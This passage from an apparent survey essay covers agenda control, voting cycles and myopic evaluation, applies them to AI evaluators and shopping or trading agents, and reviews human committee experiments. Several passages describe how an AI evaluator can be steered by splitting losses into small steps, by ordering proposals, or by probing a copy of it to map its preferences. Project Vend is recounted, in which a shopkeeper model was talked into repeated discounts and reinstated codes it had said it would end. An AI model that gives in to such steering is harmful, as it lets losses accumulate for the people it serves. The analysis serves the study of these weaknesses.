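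A business selling to such agents can gain more by replying faster than by improving the food or cutting the price, because a better or cheaper offer can't win if it arrives after the agent has paid. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race over response speed, but this is a prediction. The businesses in their market did not learn from earlier sales, so the experiment could not show them moving money from quality to speed. A platform that controls when messages arrive would have similar power over the outcome without making any offers.

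### Waiting for better terms

Other models make the opposite mistake. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated, with AI agents, a market experiment on people that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, all running the same model, traded a single good over five rounds. Each agent had a private *reservation price*, the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should accept. Agents took turns at random to improve the best standing offer on their own side or accept the best one on the other side, and each could trade once per round.

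A myopic agent would accept any price better than its reservation price. GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused such trades and improved their offers a cent at a time until the gap between the best offers to buy and sell had almost closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents traded when the gap was still about $0.50, in a market where theory predicts a price of $2.00.

| Model | Usual gap when agents traded | Trades per round (theory predicts 6) | Share of possible gains achieved |
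|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Near zero | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36% to 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $0.50 | 3.3 to 5.4 | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | About $0.25 for buyers, near zero for most sellers | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79% to 91% |

The GPT-5.4 agents often ran out of time. Each round lasted at most 300 turns, and the agents lost any trade they had not made by then. Struski and colleagues concede that a higher limit might have led to more trades, but they consider slowness a drawback in itself.

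GPT-5.4 was not hard to steer either, even though it held out. Once one side had made the opening offer, agents on the other side almost always began at their own reservation price, giving up their whole profit before any bargaining. Struski and colleagues note that these agents could have started with a more ambitious offer and revised it later.

The two studies used different models, so comparing them can't show whether newer models have become more patient or whether the setting changed their behavior. Agents in both were told to get the best deal, but the traders could always see the best standing offers on both sides, whereas the shoppers had to wait for messages that might never come. A developer's test of an agent in one kind of market may not predict whether it will wait in another.

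### Losses too small to count

An evaluator that ignores small losses can accept a large loss in pieces, as with the fifty small cuts in factory inspections. A designer who knows that the scores are accurate only to within a point might tell the evaluator to ignore any loss under 1. The evaluator then accepts x when u(x) > u(d) − 1. It would reject a single proposal that lowers the score by 27. But if the setter divides that proposal into thirty, each of which lowers the score by 0.9, all thirty pass and the score falls by the same 27.

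Updating the default causes the problem here. An evaluator that compared every proposal with the original default would accept the first loss of 0.9 but refuse the second, because it would bring the total loss to 1.8. In the example of the town with two building projects, by contrast, the evaluator needed to update the default. An evaluator could guard against both problems by comparing each proposal with the current default and the combined result with the original default.

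Small risks add up in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator ignores any risk of a serious accident below 1 in 1,000, and approves a thousand requests that each carry an independent risk just under that threshold. The chance of at least one serious accident is then about 63%.

Philosophers know this problem from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may turn the dial up one setting for $10,000, but can never turn it back. Neighboring settings feel the same, so each turn seems worth the money. Yet the high settings are agonizing, and the person would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. Quinn concluded that the self-torturer's preferences really are circular and that a theory of rational choice has to allow for this.

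A common reply is that one of the turns isn't worth $10,000, even if nobody can say which. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* compares the puzzle to the ancient one about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but five grains are not a heap, so that impression must be wrong at some point.

Elson illustrates this with a model in which each setting brings money worth 5 and the pain at setting k is about 1.333 to the power k. The tenth turn is worth taking because it adds only about 4.4 in pain, but the eleventh adds nearly 6, which outweighs the money. From setting 16 onward, the person is worse off than at the start. With vaguer preferences, the best stopping point becomes a range, and Elson argues that the person should stop somewhere inside it. On this account, the person has consistent preferences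 but wrongly assumes that every small increase in pain is worth the money.

Elson's model sets aside increases that nobody can feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy that covers those too. If the person tried the settings many times in random order, their descriptions of the pain would differ slightly from one setting to the next. They might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one up 4% of the time. That is evidence that the higher setting is more painful on average, so the person should count the increase as a drawback.

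Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the person may care only about how the pain feels now, and that some cases have no turning point. For example, if every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of cancer, a smoker faces an identical choice each time. This objection is serious for a theory of human rationality, but it matters less for an AI evaluator that already assigns a number to each loss, because the evaluator can keep a running total. If single scores are too noisy to show a small loss, averaging many scores may reveal it.

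Anthropic's *Project Vend* is a rough real-world parallel. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into one discount code after another over Slack, got it to lower prices it had already quoted, and received some items free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned the discounts, the model announced that it would end the codes, but it brought them back within days. The model may not have been weighing each loss and dismissing it as small, since Anthropic suspects that training it to be helpful made it too willing to agree. The shop's steepest fall in value came from a large purchase of metal cubes that the model then priced below cost, rather than from these concessions.

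Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the next phase, which used newer Claude models and an AI manager that could refuse concessions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.

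## Sequences of majority votes among myopic voters

When the members of a group want different things, an agenda setter can steer the group even if no member makes a mistake. Adding a second approver or a whole committee, a common safeguard against one evaluator's mistakes, does not prevent this.

### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

In the example of the committee that moved from D to A, Ali and colleagues give the agenda setter the ranking A, B, C, D, so the committee starts with the policy the setter likes least. The shortest route to A goes through C and then B, because D beats both A and B, and C beats A.

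| Policy in force | Voters in favor | Voter 1's ranking of it | Voter 2's | Voter 3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (start) | | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| C | 2 and 3 | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| B | 1 and 2 | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| A | 1 and 3 | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

Each voter wins two of the three votes, moving up one place each time, but loses the other and drops three places. Everyone finishes one place lower, though a voter who counted only wins and losses would think the meeting had gone well.

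A motion to return to D would now pass unanimously, but only the setter can propose it. Foresight doesn't reliably protect voters either, since Ali and colleagues show that a setter with real-time agenda control can get A even from sophisticated voters.

### Which outcomes a setter can reach

An option is *reachable* if a chain of options leads to it from the default and a majority prefers each option in the chain to the one before. A committee of myopic voters accepts every step of such a chain, so the setter can get any reachable option by proposing the chain in order. The setter can't get anything else, because the proposals the committee accepts always form such a chain. With m options, m − 1 votes are enough, because if a chain repeats an option, the setter can skip the steps from the first occurrence to the second.

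This result goes back to *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (Miller, 1977), which also covers the case where every option on a list must come to a vote. In that case, the possible winners are the members of the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) explains why. The first member of the top cycle to reach the ballot beats the current default, and after that only another member can replace it. Conversely, for any member of the top cycle, the options can be ordered so that this member comes first and each option beats the next. Voting on them in reverse order makes that member win.

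In the example, the top cycle contains all four policies, including A. If there is a Condorcet winner, it forms a top cycle by itself and wins under every order.

A setter who may leave options out has more strategies available. Ali and colleagues vary the example so that B beats both A and D, while A now beats C. The setter could propose B at once, but would then be stuck with it, because B beats A. If voters are myopic, the setter does better by proposing C, which the setter likes less than B, and then A, without ever putting B to a vote.

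The consistency of individual voters doesn't limit the possible chains either. Miller cites a 1953 theorem by McGarvey, which shows that any pattern of two-way majorities, even a circular one, can arise from some group of voters who each rank the options consistently.

### McKelvey's theorem

When policies are amounts rather than items on a short list, the setter can write new proposals as needed. Suppose three councillors decide how much to change a town's spending on roads and schools, in millions of dollars. Voter 1 wants no change, or (0, 0). Voter 2 wants 10 more for roads, (10, 0), and voter 3 wants 10 more for schools, (0, 10). Each voter prefers the policy with the shortest straight-line distance to their preferred one, called their *ideal point*. The default raises both budgets by 3. The setter wants to cut both by 4, but all three voters would reject that if it were proposed immediately.

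*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses geometry to show what the setter can propose instead. The setter draws a line through two voters' ideal points and reflects the default across it. Each voter's ideal point is exactly as far from the reflection as from the default. A proposal just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both ideal points than the default is, so both voters vote for it.

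The line through the ideal points of voters 2 and 3 contains all policies that add up to 10. The mirror image of (3, 3) across it is (7, 7), so the setter proposes (6, 6). Repeating the step with other pairs of voters gives this sequence:

| Vote | Policy adopted (roads, schools) | Voters in favor | Distance from voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
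| 1 | (6, 6) | 2 and 3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | (6, −5) | 1 and 2 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| 3 | (14, 3) | 2 and 3 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 |
| 4 | (−13, 3) | 1 and 3 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | all three | 5.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

All three voters would have rejected the final cut at the start, but they vote for it at the end because the default by then is a cut of 13 to the roads budget, which they all like even less. The final cut still leaves each of them further from their ideal than they were at the start.

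McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this is the normal case. If policies vary in two or more dimensions, voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal, and every policy loses to some other, then a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. One way to build such a chain, as in the example, is to move the default far from the center. The committee will then accept almost any policy closer to the center, including the one the setter wanted.

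*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that the result doesn't depend on straight-line distances. If each voter's preferences vary continuously and no two voters' preferences coincide locally, an agenda can reach virtually any point, including policies that every voter ranks below some available alternative.

### Where the theorem fails, and what slows the setter down

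The theorem does not apply if some policy is unbeaten. A line is a *median line* if no more than half the ideal points lie on either side of it. With an odd number of voters who prefer closer policies, a point is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. In the town example, the three sides of the triangle formed by the ideal points are median lines, and they don't all meet at one point. If voter 3 instead wanted 5 more for roads and nothing for schools, all three ideal points would lie on one line, and the middle one would be unbeaten. A majority would then always prefer whichever policy was closer to that middle point, so the setter could move the default closer to it but never further away.

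In two dimensions, this takes a coincidence that a small change in one voter's views can undo, but in one dimension it's routine. Suppose the committee decides only the school budget and has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each voter has a favorite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter's favorite is then a Condorcet winner, and the majority preferences of an odd number of voters contain no cycle. The setter still has some power. If the median voter wants 50 and judges budgets only by their distance from 50, a default of 20 lets the setter pass a budget of 79. No number of further votes can push it higher, because the median voter, and a majority with them, will accept only budgets closer to 50.

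Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't give the number of votes the setter needs. Feld and colleagues address this using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its center is roughly the middle of the committee's opinions, and its radius r measures how far the committee is from having an unbeaten point. Each vote can move the default away from the center by at most 2r. In the town example, r is about 2.9, which is large compared with the distances between voters. If r were 0.1, moving the default outward by 10 would take at least 50 votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most committees, especially those with many members.

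Limiting how far each proposal can be from the default slows the setter further. In one calculation, r is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 away from the default. A single vote can then move the default outward by only about 0.6 when it is 10 from the center and by at most 0.2 when it is 30 from the center, though moving it back toward the center remains easy.

Feld and colleagues conclude that the "chaos theorems" overstate the setter's practical power, since a long agenda that swings between extremes is hard to put before a legislature. That argument is weaker for a committee of AI voters, because software can hold 50 votes in a minute and the voters don't get tired or suspicious unless someone designs them to. They also apply the myopic rule to differences so small that people might not bother to vote on them. The bound of 2r per vote still holds, so a large and varied committee is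 harder to move than a small one, but the need for many votes gives little protection unless the rules cap how many can be held.

### How the voting procedure changes the outcome

Voting rules can also decide whether a Condorcet winner prevails. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives an example with three voters and four options, here called P, Q, R and S:

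| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R | S |
| 2 | S | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P | S |

P beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order. It can lose under the successive procedure. Studies of parliaments usually assume that voters in this procedure know the whole list and vote for an option only if they prefer it to everything still to come. Suppose P comes first and Q second. Voter 2 rejects P to wait for S, and voter 3 rejects it to wait for Q, so P fails by two votes to one. Q then passes because voters 1 and 3 prefer it to both R and S, even though voters 1 and 2 prefer P to Q.

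A myopic voter doesn't reject a proposal it prefers to the default in order to get a better one later. When S is the default, myopic voters approve either P or R if it comes first, because voters 1 and 3 prefer both to S. The setter can therefore get R by proposing it first, even though all three voters prefer Q to R.

| Order of proposals (S is the default) | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure, voters holding out | Successive procedure, myopic voters |
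|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P | Q | P |
| R, Q, P | P | P | R |

With myopic voters, the successive procedure can end the meeting before a Condorcet winner comes to a vote. But unlike the amendment procedure, it can't leave every voter worse off than the original default, because any proposal that passes has beaten that default directly.

Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that, when voters hold out, the successive procedure guarantees victory to a Condorcet winner only if it comes in one of the last two places. Yang adds that such voters are more open to agenda control under this procedure than under the amendment procedure. Any option that can win under some order in the amendment procedure can also win under some order in the successive procedure, but not vice versa.

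Bringing in the original default last removes the amendment procedure's worst outcomes, because a proposal must then beat the policy the committee started with in order to win. According to Feld and colleagues, Anglo-American parliamentary rules normally use this order. In the first example, A would face D in the last vote and lose by three votes to none.

### How hard it is to find a winning agenda

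Bredereck and colleagues give fast methods for finding the right sequence under both procedures, so the difficulty of the computation doesn't protect a committee. Their methods assume that the setter knows every voter's full ranking and that the voters are sincere.

For the amendment procedure, the method first finds which option wins each two-way vote, then checks whether the setter's favorite is in the top cycle. If it is, the method finds a loop through every option in the top cycle and follows it backward, so that the favorite comes last. With n voters and m options, the number of steps grows in proportion to nm² + m³. For 1,000 voters and 100 options, this is about ten million steps, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

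For the successive procedure, Bredereck and colleagues assume that voters reject an option if they prefer any later one. The method builds the agenda from back to front. It puts the setter's favorite last, then repeatedly adds to the front an option that will fail there because no majority prefers it to everything behind it. It stops when it has placed every option, or when every remaining option would pass, in which case no order makes the favorite win.

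The problem becomes much harder when the setter knows only part of each voter's ranking. Deciding whether an option could win at all is then NP-complete for both procedures, even with a fixed agenda, so no known method stays fast on all large cases. The problem is still manageable when there are only a few options.

Human voters have some protection because an agenda setter rarely knows all their rankings. A setter with a copy of an AI voter can find out its ranking by asking it to compare every pair of options, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 options. The answers may be noisy, but the setter can repeat the close comparisons.

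Sometimes the setter doesn't need the information. In the first example, the sequence C, B, A is the setter's own ranking from worst to best, without the default. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies a related task, in which a committee must rank all the options, such as job candidates, through a series of two-way votes. When one vote puts x above y and another puts y above z, the committee ranks x above z without a further vote. The chair chooses which pairs come up but knows nothing about how the members will vote.

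In Curello and Sinander's model, the chair can start with a vote between the two options the chair likes least, put the winner against the third-least favorite, and continue up to the favorite. The overall winner goes to the top of the ranking, and the chair repeats the process with the remaining options. Whatever the members' views, knowing them in advance wouldn't have let the chair obtain an unambiguously better ranking, though it can still help a chair who cares mainly about the top place. The result assumes that votes on a pair don't depend on what happened earlier, which is true of myopic voters. Curello and Sinander point out that it also covers a single leader with inconsistent judgments and a "crafty advisor" who chooses which comparisons to ask for. An AI evaluator with cyclic preferences would be in the same position as the leader.

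When Bredereck and colleagues tested their methods on real voting data, they also found that the setter very rarely had an agenda available that would change the winner in the setter's favor. For the amendment procedure, this means that most options were outside the top cycle. However, those tests used a fixed list of options, whereas McKelvey's setter can write new ones. The sequence in the town example depends on proposals, such as (14, 3), that no voter would have put forward.

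### When a committee of AI voters would have cycles

Copies of one model with the same instructions and the same goal should rarely disagree. If they share one consistent ranking, the majority shares it too, and the committee is as safe as a single evaluator with fixed scores. Voting among copies, like querying one model repeatedly, reduces random errors. If each copy mistakenly accepts a worse option one time in ten, and the errors are independent, a majority of five copies does so less than one time in a hundred. But voting doesn't remove a cycle in the model's own preferences.

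Majority votes can form a cycle when voters have different goals, even if the voters run on the same model. If a company gave each of three copies one criterion from the earlier supplier example, their majority votes would form the same cycle, although each copy would be consistent.

Delegates for different people inherit their principals' disagreements, like the agents in the Stanford class. Cycles can arise even when the proposals have nothing to do with each other. In a pattern that Miller describes, which would fit shareholder voting, three delegates consider a climate report and a cap on executive pay:

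- Delegate 1 wants both.
- Delegate 2 wants the report but cares more about stopping the cap.
- Delegate 3 wants the cap but cares more about stopping the report.

The report passes with the votes of delegates 1 and 2, and the cap passes with those of 1 and 3. But delegates 2 and 3 both prefer having neither measure to having both. If the setter then proposes repealing both in a single motion, it passes and the committee is back where it began. Miller calls the group that repeals them a "coalition of minorities", because each of its members was in the minority on the issue they cared about most.

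How common such cycles are depends on how people's preferences vary. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study this for people who rank a language model's responses to a prompt. Developers use such rankings to train models. They simulated different ways of dividing the population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle.

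With many responses, they prove that a cycle is almost certain. For n responses and at least three people, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

The proof assumes each person has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of everyone else's. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, so no response is better than another on average. A more realistic version gives each response a positive weight. A person's first choice is drawn with probability proportional to the weights, then their second choice is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If one response has ten times the weight of another, people prefer it about 91% of the time. The theorem still holds if the weights stay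 between two fixed positive limits as the number of responses grows, but the constants depend on those limits and on the number of people.

These assumptions may make cycles more likely than they are in practice. People who share a culture or read the same news don't form independent rankings, and AI delegates built on one model may share its biases. The theorem's constants are also unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate how likely a cycle is among ten responses. And a cycle among mediocre responses is harmless to a committee that has a Condorcet winner on the ballot.

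Liu and colleagues partly answer the last point. Under the same assumptions, the probability that some response is a Condorcet winner also tends to zero, though much more slowly. With three people, it falls roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many responses.

The result is consistent with the rarity of successful agenda control in real voting data, because the two concern different situations. A committee choosing from a short list of options that others wrote may seldom have a cycle, but a setter who can easily generate hundreds of versions of a proposal with a language model has many more chances to find one.

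A designer could avoid the committee's cycles by replacing it with one evaluator that gives every option a score. Developers do something similar when they train a *reward model*, which scores responses, on many people's preferences. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, the evaluator must overrule at least one majority. In the first example, it could rank the policies C, D, A, B, which contradicts only the majority that prefers B to C. Starting from D, it would accept C and then reject both B and A. The setter could no longer lead the group to a policy that everyone likes less than D, but voters 1 and 2 would be overruled on B versus C despite being a majority.

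## Experiments on agenda control in human committees

The theory of vote sequences assumes that an agenda setter knows how the members will vote. Experimenters have tested agenda control in human committees, whose members may look ahead, trade favors or refuse an offer because it seems unfair.

### The flying club

One of the first tests took place at a real meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) starts with a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to own, and of which types. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were both members, with preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had narrowed the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but the members still held strong and conflicting opinions. At a single meeting, the club decided by majority vote and chose the fleet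 that Plott and Levine had designed the agenda to produce.

Plott and Levine followed the club's meeting with laboratory experiments, because a single meeting could have gone their way by luck. They concluded from the experiments that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental. However, they claim only that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough "within a range of circumstances", and write that nobody yet knew how far that range extended.

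In the process they studied, people vote between sets of options, and each vote eliminates one set. To see how this gives the setter power, suppose a club has three possible fleets and the members rank them as follows:

| Share of members | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Small planes | Mixed fleet | Large planes |
| 35% | Large planes | Mixed fleet | Small planes |
| 25% | Mixed fleet | Small planes | Large planes |

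The mixed fleet is the Condorcet winner, since it beats small planes by 60% to 40% and large planes by 65% to 35%. Suppose the chair first asks whether the club should have one type of plane or a mixture, and members vote for whichever answer keeps their favorite fleet available. Then 75% choose one type, which eliminates the mixed fleet, and small planes beat large ones in the second vote. If the chair had first asked whether to buy any large planes, 60% would have said yes, and the mixed fleet would have won the second vote.

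The definition of sincere voting for two options doesn't determine how a member should vote on the chair's first question. A member who loves large planes could vote for one type to keep large planes available, or for a mixture because one type might mean small planes, the worst outcome. Another member might compare the average appeal of the two sets. In this example, everyone who tries to avoid their worst outcome votes for a mixture. The chair's plan therefore works only if more than two thirds of the members whose favorite is a single type vote to keep that favorite available.

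Plott and Levine's model treats each person as drawing a decision rule at random from several, so the setter needs to know roughly how common each rule is, but not which member uses which. The model also gives the setter a reason to prefer questions that lead to the same outcome under most of the likely rules. In an earlier working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), they argued that the agenda's influence is systematic enough for a mathematical model to capture, and that this has practical importance.

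### Committees with and without a gatekeeper

McKelvey's theorem shows that a setter can lead myopic voters almost anywhere when every policy can be beaten by another, but it doesn't imply that committees wander when nobody is leading them. Palfrey's survey *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (2005) describes an experiment that Morris Fiorina and Plott published in 1978, with 65 committees of five people. Each committee chose a point on a grid, and each member's payment depended on how close the point was to their own ideal. Any member could propose ending the meeting or propose a new point, which became the default if it won a majority.

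When an unbeaten point existed, most committees ended near it, though few chose it exactly. Fiorina and Plott then moved one member's ideal point slightly so that no unbeaten point remained, and the outcomes still clustered in much the same way. This is good evidence against the idea that majority rule is chaotic by itself. It is weaker evidence about what a determined setter could achieve, because no member of these committees controlled the proposals.

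In 1982, Plott and Roger Kormendi made one person in each committee of five a gatekeeper, who could make proposals and block anyone else's. The theory predicts that the outcome will lie on the line between the unbeaten point and the gatekeeper's ideal point, because the gatekeeper can block any move back toward the unbeaten point. According to Palfrey, the results matched this prediction closely.

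Other experiments found that agenda setters sometimes take less than their formal power allows, a limit missing from the theory. In 1984, Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller noticed that in an earlier gatekeeper experiment, the outcome predicted by theory also gave something to everyone. They redesigned the payments so that the predicted outcome and the fair one were different. In this small sample, eight of the ten committees chose the fair outcome and two chose the predicted one. Eavey and Miller also ran committees whose setter could make only one proposal, and those setters also left something for the others.

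### Learning to vote strategically

Sophisticated voting could also limit a setter's power, if people do it. Herzberg and Wilson (1988) note in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* that formal models commonly assumed, on little evidence, that both legislators and school board members vote this way. Their laboratory experiments, which used a simplified agenda, contradict the claim that such voting is ubiquitous.

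Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, tested whether people learn to vote strategically. Their committees voted through a fixed agenda of two-way choices. People began by voting myopically, and strategic voting became more common with experience. Giving people the same preferences in successive meetings was more effective at speeding up this learning than giving them public information about how many voters had each set of preferences.

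This is likely because the numbers only help someone who can work out what they imply by backward induction. Someone who has already been through the same agenda has seen how it ends and can try something different next time. The flying club's members met only once, so they couldn't learn this way.

A setter can keep power even as voters learn. Eckel and Holt note that a setter who knows whether people vote myopically or strategically can control the committee's decision on the kind of agenda they studied. The earlier committee of three voters and four policies shows why this knowledge matters. D is the default, and the setter prefers A, then B, then C, then D.

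| Fixed agenda | Outcome with myopic voters | Outcome with strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| C, then B, then A | A | C |
| B, then C | C | B |

With the second agenda, myopic voters reject B because two of the three prefer D, and then they accept C. Strategic voters realize that rejecting B would lead to C, so voters 1 and 2, who prefer B to C, pass B immediately. A setter who expects myopic voters should announce the first agenda, which yields A. If the voters turn out to be strategic, that agenda yields only C, while the second would have yielded B. If the committee is still learning to vote strategically, the setter has to guess which agenda will give the better result.

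A 1991 experiment by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson suggests that people can look ahead when the danger is simple enough. They charged every member a fee whenever a proposal passed. Palfrey reports that this made members more reluctant to accept changes, and that some committees never left a bad default. A voter might reject a proposal that was better than the default for fear that it would lead to further changes and more fees. Palfrey sees this as a sign that the voters were not myopic. But this caution didn't require them to work out a particular sequence of later votes, so the result is consistent with Herzberg and Wilson's earlier doubts about sophisticated voting.

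*Agendas and Strategic Voting* describes a classroom exercise on the same problem. Students vote on whether to fund a highway, then on whether to fund a school, and finally on whether to keep the funded projects or have neither. The class can approve each project separately even though most students would rather have neither than both. Unlike the town that approved a library and a theatre, the class can reverse those approvals in the last vote.

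### Trading votes with the chair

Voters in those experiments responded to the agenda by choosing among outcomes, but voters can also respond to one another. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* presents a game designed so that a chair should gain nothing from the order of proposals unless people return favors.

Three people voted on three proposals, one after another, by simple majority. Each proposal gave a different member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the others. Any number of proposals could pass, and if all three did, everyone gained 2 points. But each proposal hurt two of the three members, and nobody could make a binding promise or even talk to the others. Selfish members would therefore reject all three proposals in any order, and so would myopic members.

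Fischbacher and Schudy compared committees in which a computer set the order at random with committees in which a chair chose it. They also compared secret ballots, where members learned only the result, with open ballots, where members saw how each person had voted. The 225 participants played 12 periods. Chairs kept their role throughout, but the groups changed every period, so nobody could build a reputation.

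The members supported proposals that benefited them 99% of the time. More surprisingly, they often supported proposals that cost them points, especially early ones:

| Ballot and choice of order | Votes for the first proposal by members it hurt | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, random | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Secret, chair | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Open, random | 67% | 40% | 15% |
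| Open, chair | 75% | 51% | 28% |

A member who supports the first proposal can hope that its beneficiary will return the favor on a later vote. No votes remain after the third proposal, so a member who would be worse off under it has nothing to gain within that period by supporting it. The first position is therefore valuable, and chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of cases, second in 31% and last in 8%. They chose the first position more often as the experiment went on.

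Open ballots made trades much easier, because members could return favors to the people who had helped them. The beneficiary of the first proposal rarely helped members who had refused to support it, backing the second proposal about 5% of the time and the third 3% of the time when those members stood to benefit. Fischbacher and Schudy calculated how much a member gained on average, over the rest of the period, by supporting the first proposal instead of opposing it. Under a chair with open ballots, the beneficiary of the second proposal gained 2.40 points and the beneficiary of the third gained 1.58. With secret ballots, both lost slightly. So in the open committees, helping the chair was often in a member's interest, even though the member immediately lost 2 points.

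Members hurt by the chosen order punished the chair by supporting the chair's proposal less often, mainly when a secret ballot hid their votes. Members who benefited from the order supported the chair more. The punishment was too weak to stop chairs from taking the best place in the order.

In secret ballots, chairs whose own proposal had passed first were more likely than other members in the same position to support later proposals. Chairs supported the second proposal 46% of the time and the third 48% of the time, compared with 30% and 13% for other members. In open ballots the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that chairs may feel more responsible because they chose the order. More proposals passed when a chair set the order than when the order was random. Each passed proposal adds 2 points to the group's total, so the chair's control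 did not simply transfer points from the others.

This result complicates the case against myopic evaluation. In this game, a committee of myopic voters would give the chair no advantage, but everyone would end with 0 when they could have had 2. Voters who are willing to return favors can gain from trade, but the chair can then take a larger share of the gains.

### Offers that exploit a weak position

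*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studies a different source of power, the right to make the first offer. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol, and the first offer to pass ends the bargaining. If all three offers fail, each person receives a fixed amount.

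Suppose these amounts are $0.10 for Alice, $0.30 for Bob and $0.40 for Carol. Carol looks strong, because she has the best default and makes the last offer. Reasoning back from the end shows that she is weak:

| Offer that would pass in | Proposer | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | Carol | $0.10 | $0 | $0.90 |
| Round 2 | Bob | $0.10 | $0.90 | $0 |
| Round 1 | Alice | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |

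In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for $0.10, which is cheaper than Bob's. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would offer Alice the same $0.10 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore has nothing to gain by rejecting Alice's first offer, so in theory she accepts $0 and Alice takes the whole dollar.

Real proposers took much less. Agranov and colleagues ran games of one, two and three rounds with experienced participants at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. In three-round games, the first proposer's share averaged less than half. The Caltech results show how offers changed with the number of rounds:

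| Rounds | Offers that gave a real share to only one partner | Proposer's average share in such offers to a weak partner | Equal splits among those offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 77% | 9% |
| 2 | About the same | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | 77% | Just over 50% | 62% |

In the one-round games, Caltech students who made an offer to a single partner always picked the weak one. In the three-round games, a quarter of such offers went to the partner who was strong according to the theory. Irvine students, who have lower average scores on standardized mathematics tests, had more trouble. When they knew the order of future proposers, only 54% of their three-round offers to a single partner went to the weak one, and as many as 90% of those were equal splits.

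A general taste for fairness can't explain why proposers shared so much more in the longer games, since the same taste should have affected the short ones. Agranov and colleagues argue that people found it hard to tell who was weak, and that proposers couldn't count on weak partners to recognize their own weakness. The votes support this. Caltech voters showed no sign of caring about fairness in one- and two-round games, but they did in three-round games. At Irvine, fairness already mattered in two-round games.

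The proposers fell far short of the theoretical maximum, but Agranov and colleagues calculated which offers would have earned them the most given how people actually voted, and the offers they made to weak partners were nearly optimal. If Alice had tried to keep the whole dollar, Carol would probably have voted no.

### Replacing the people with AI evaluators

Participants in Eckel and Holt's meetings gradually stopped voting myopically because they remembered how the agenda had ended. An AI evaluator that receives each proposal in a separate call is in some ways always like a participant in the first meeting. It can repeat the same mistake in its hundredth meeting unless its developer changes the instructions or supplies a record of earlier meetings. If models respond as people did, a record of how the same agenda ended before would help the evaluator more than a list of the other voters'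 preferences, but none of these experiments tested that on a model.

Plott and Levine had to estimate how common each decision rule was among the club's members. A setter facing an AI evaluator can instead test a copy of it repeatedly and see which rule its answers fit, as long as the copy behaves like the evaluator in use.

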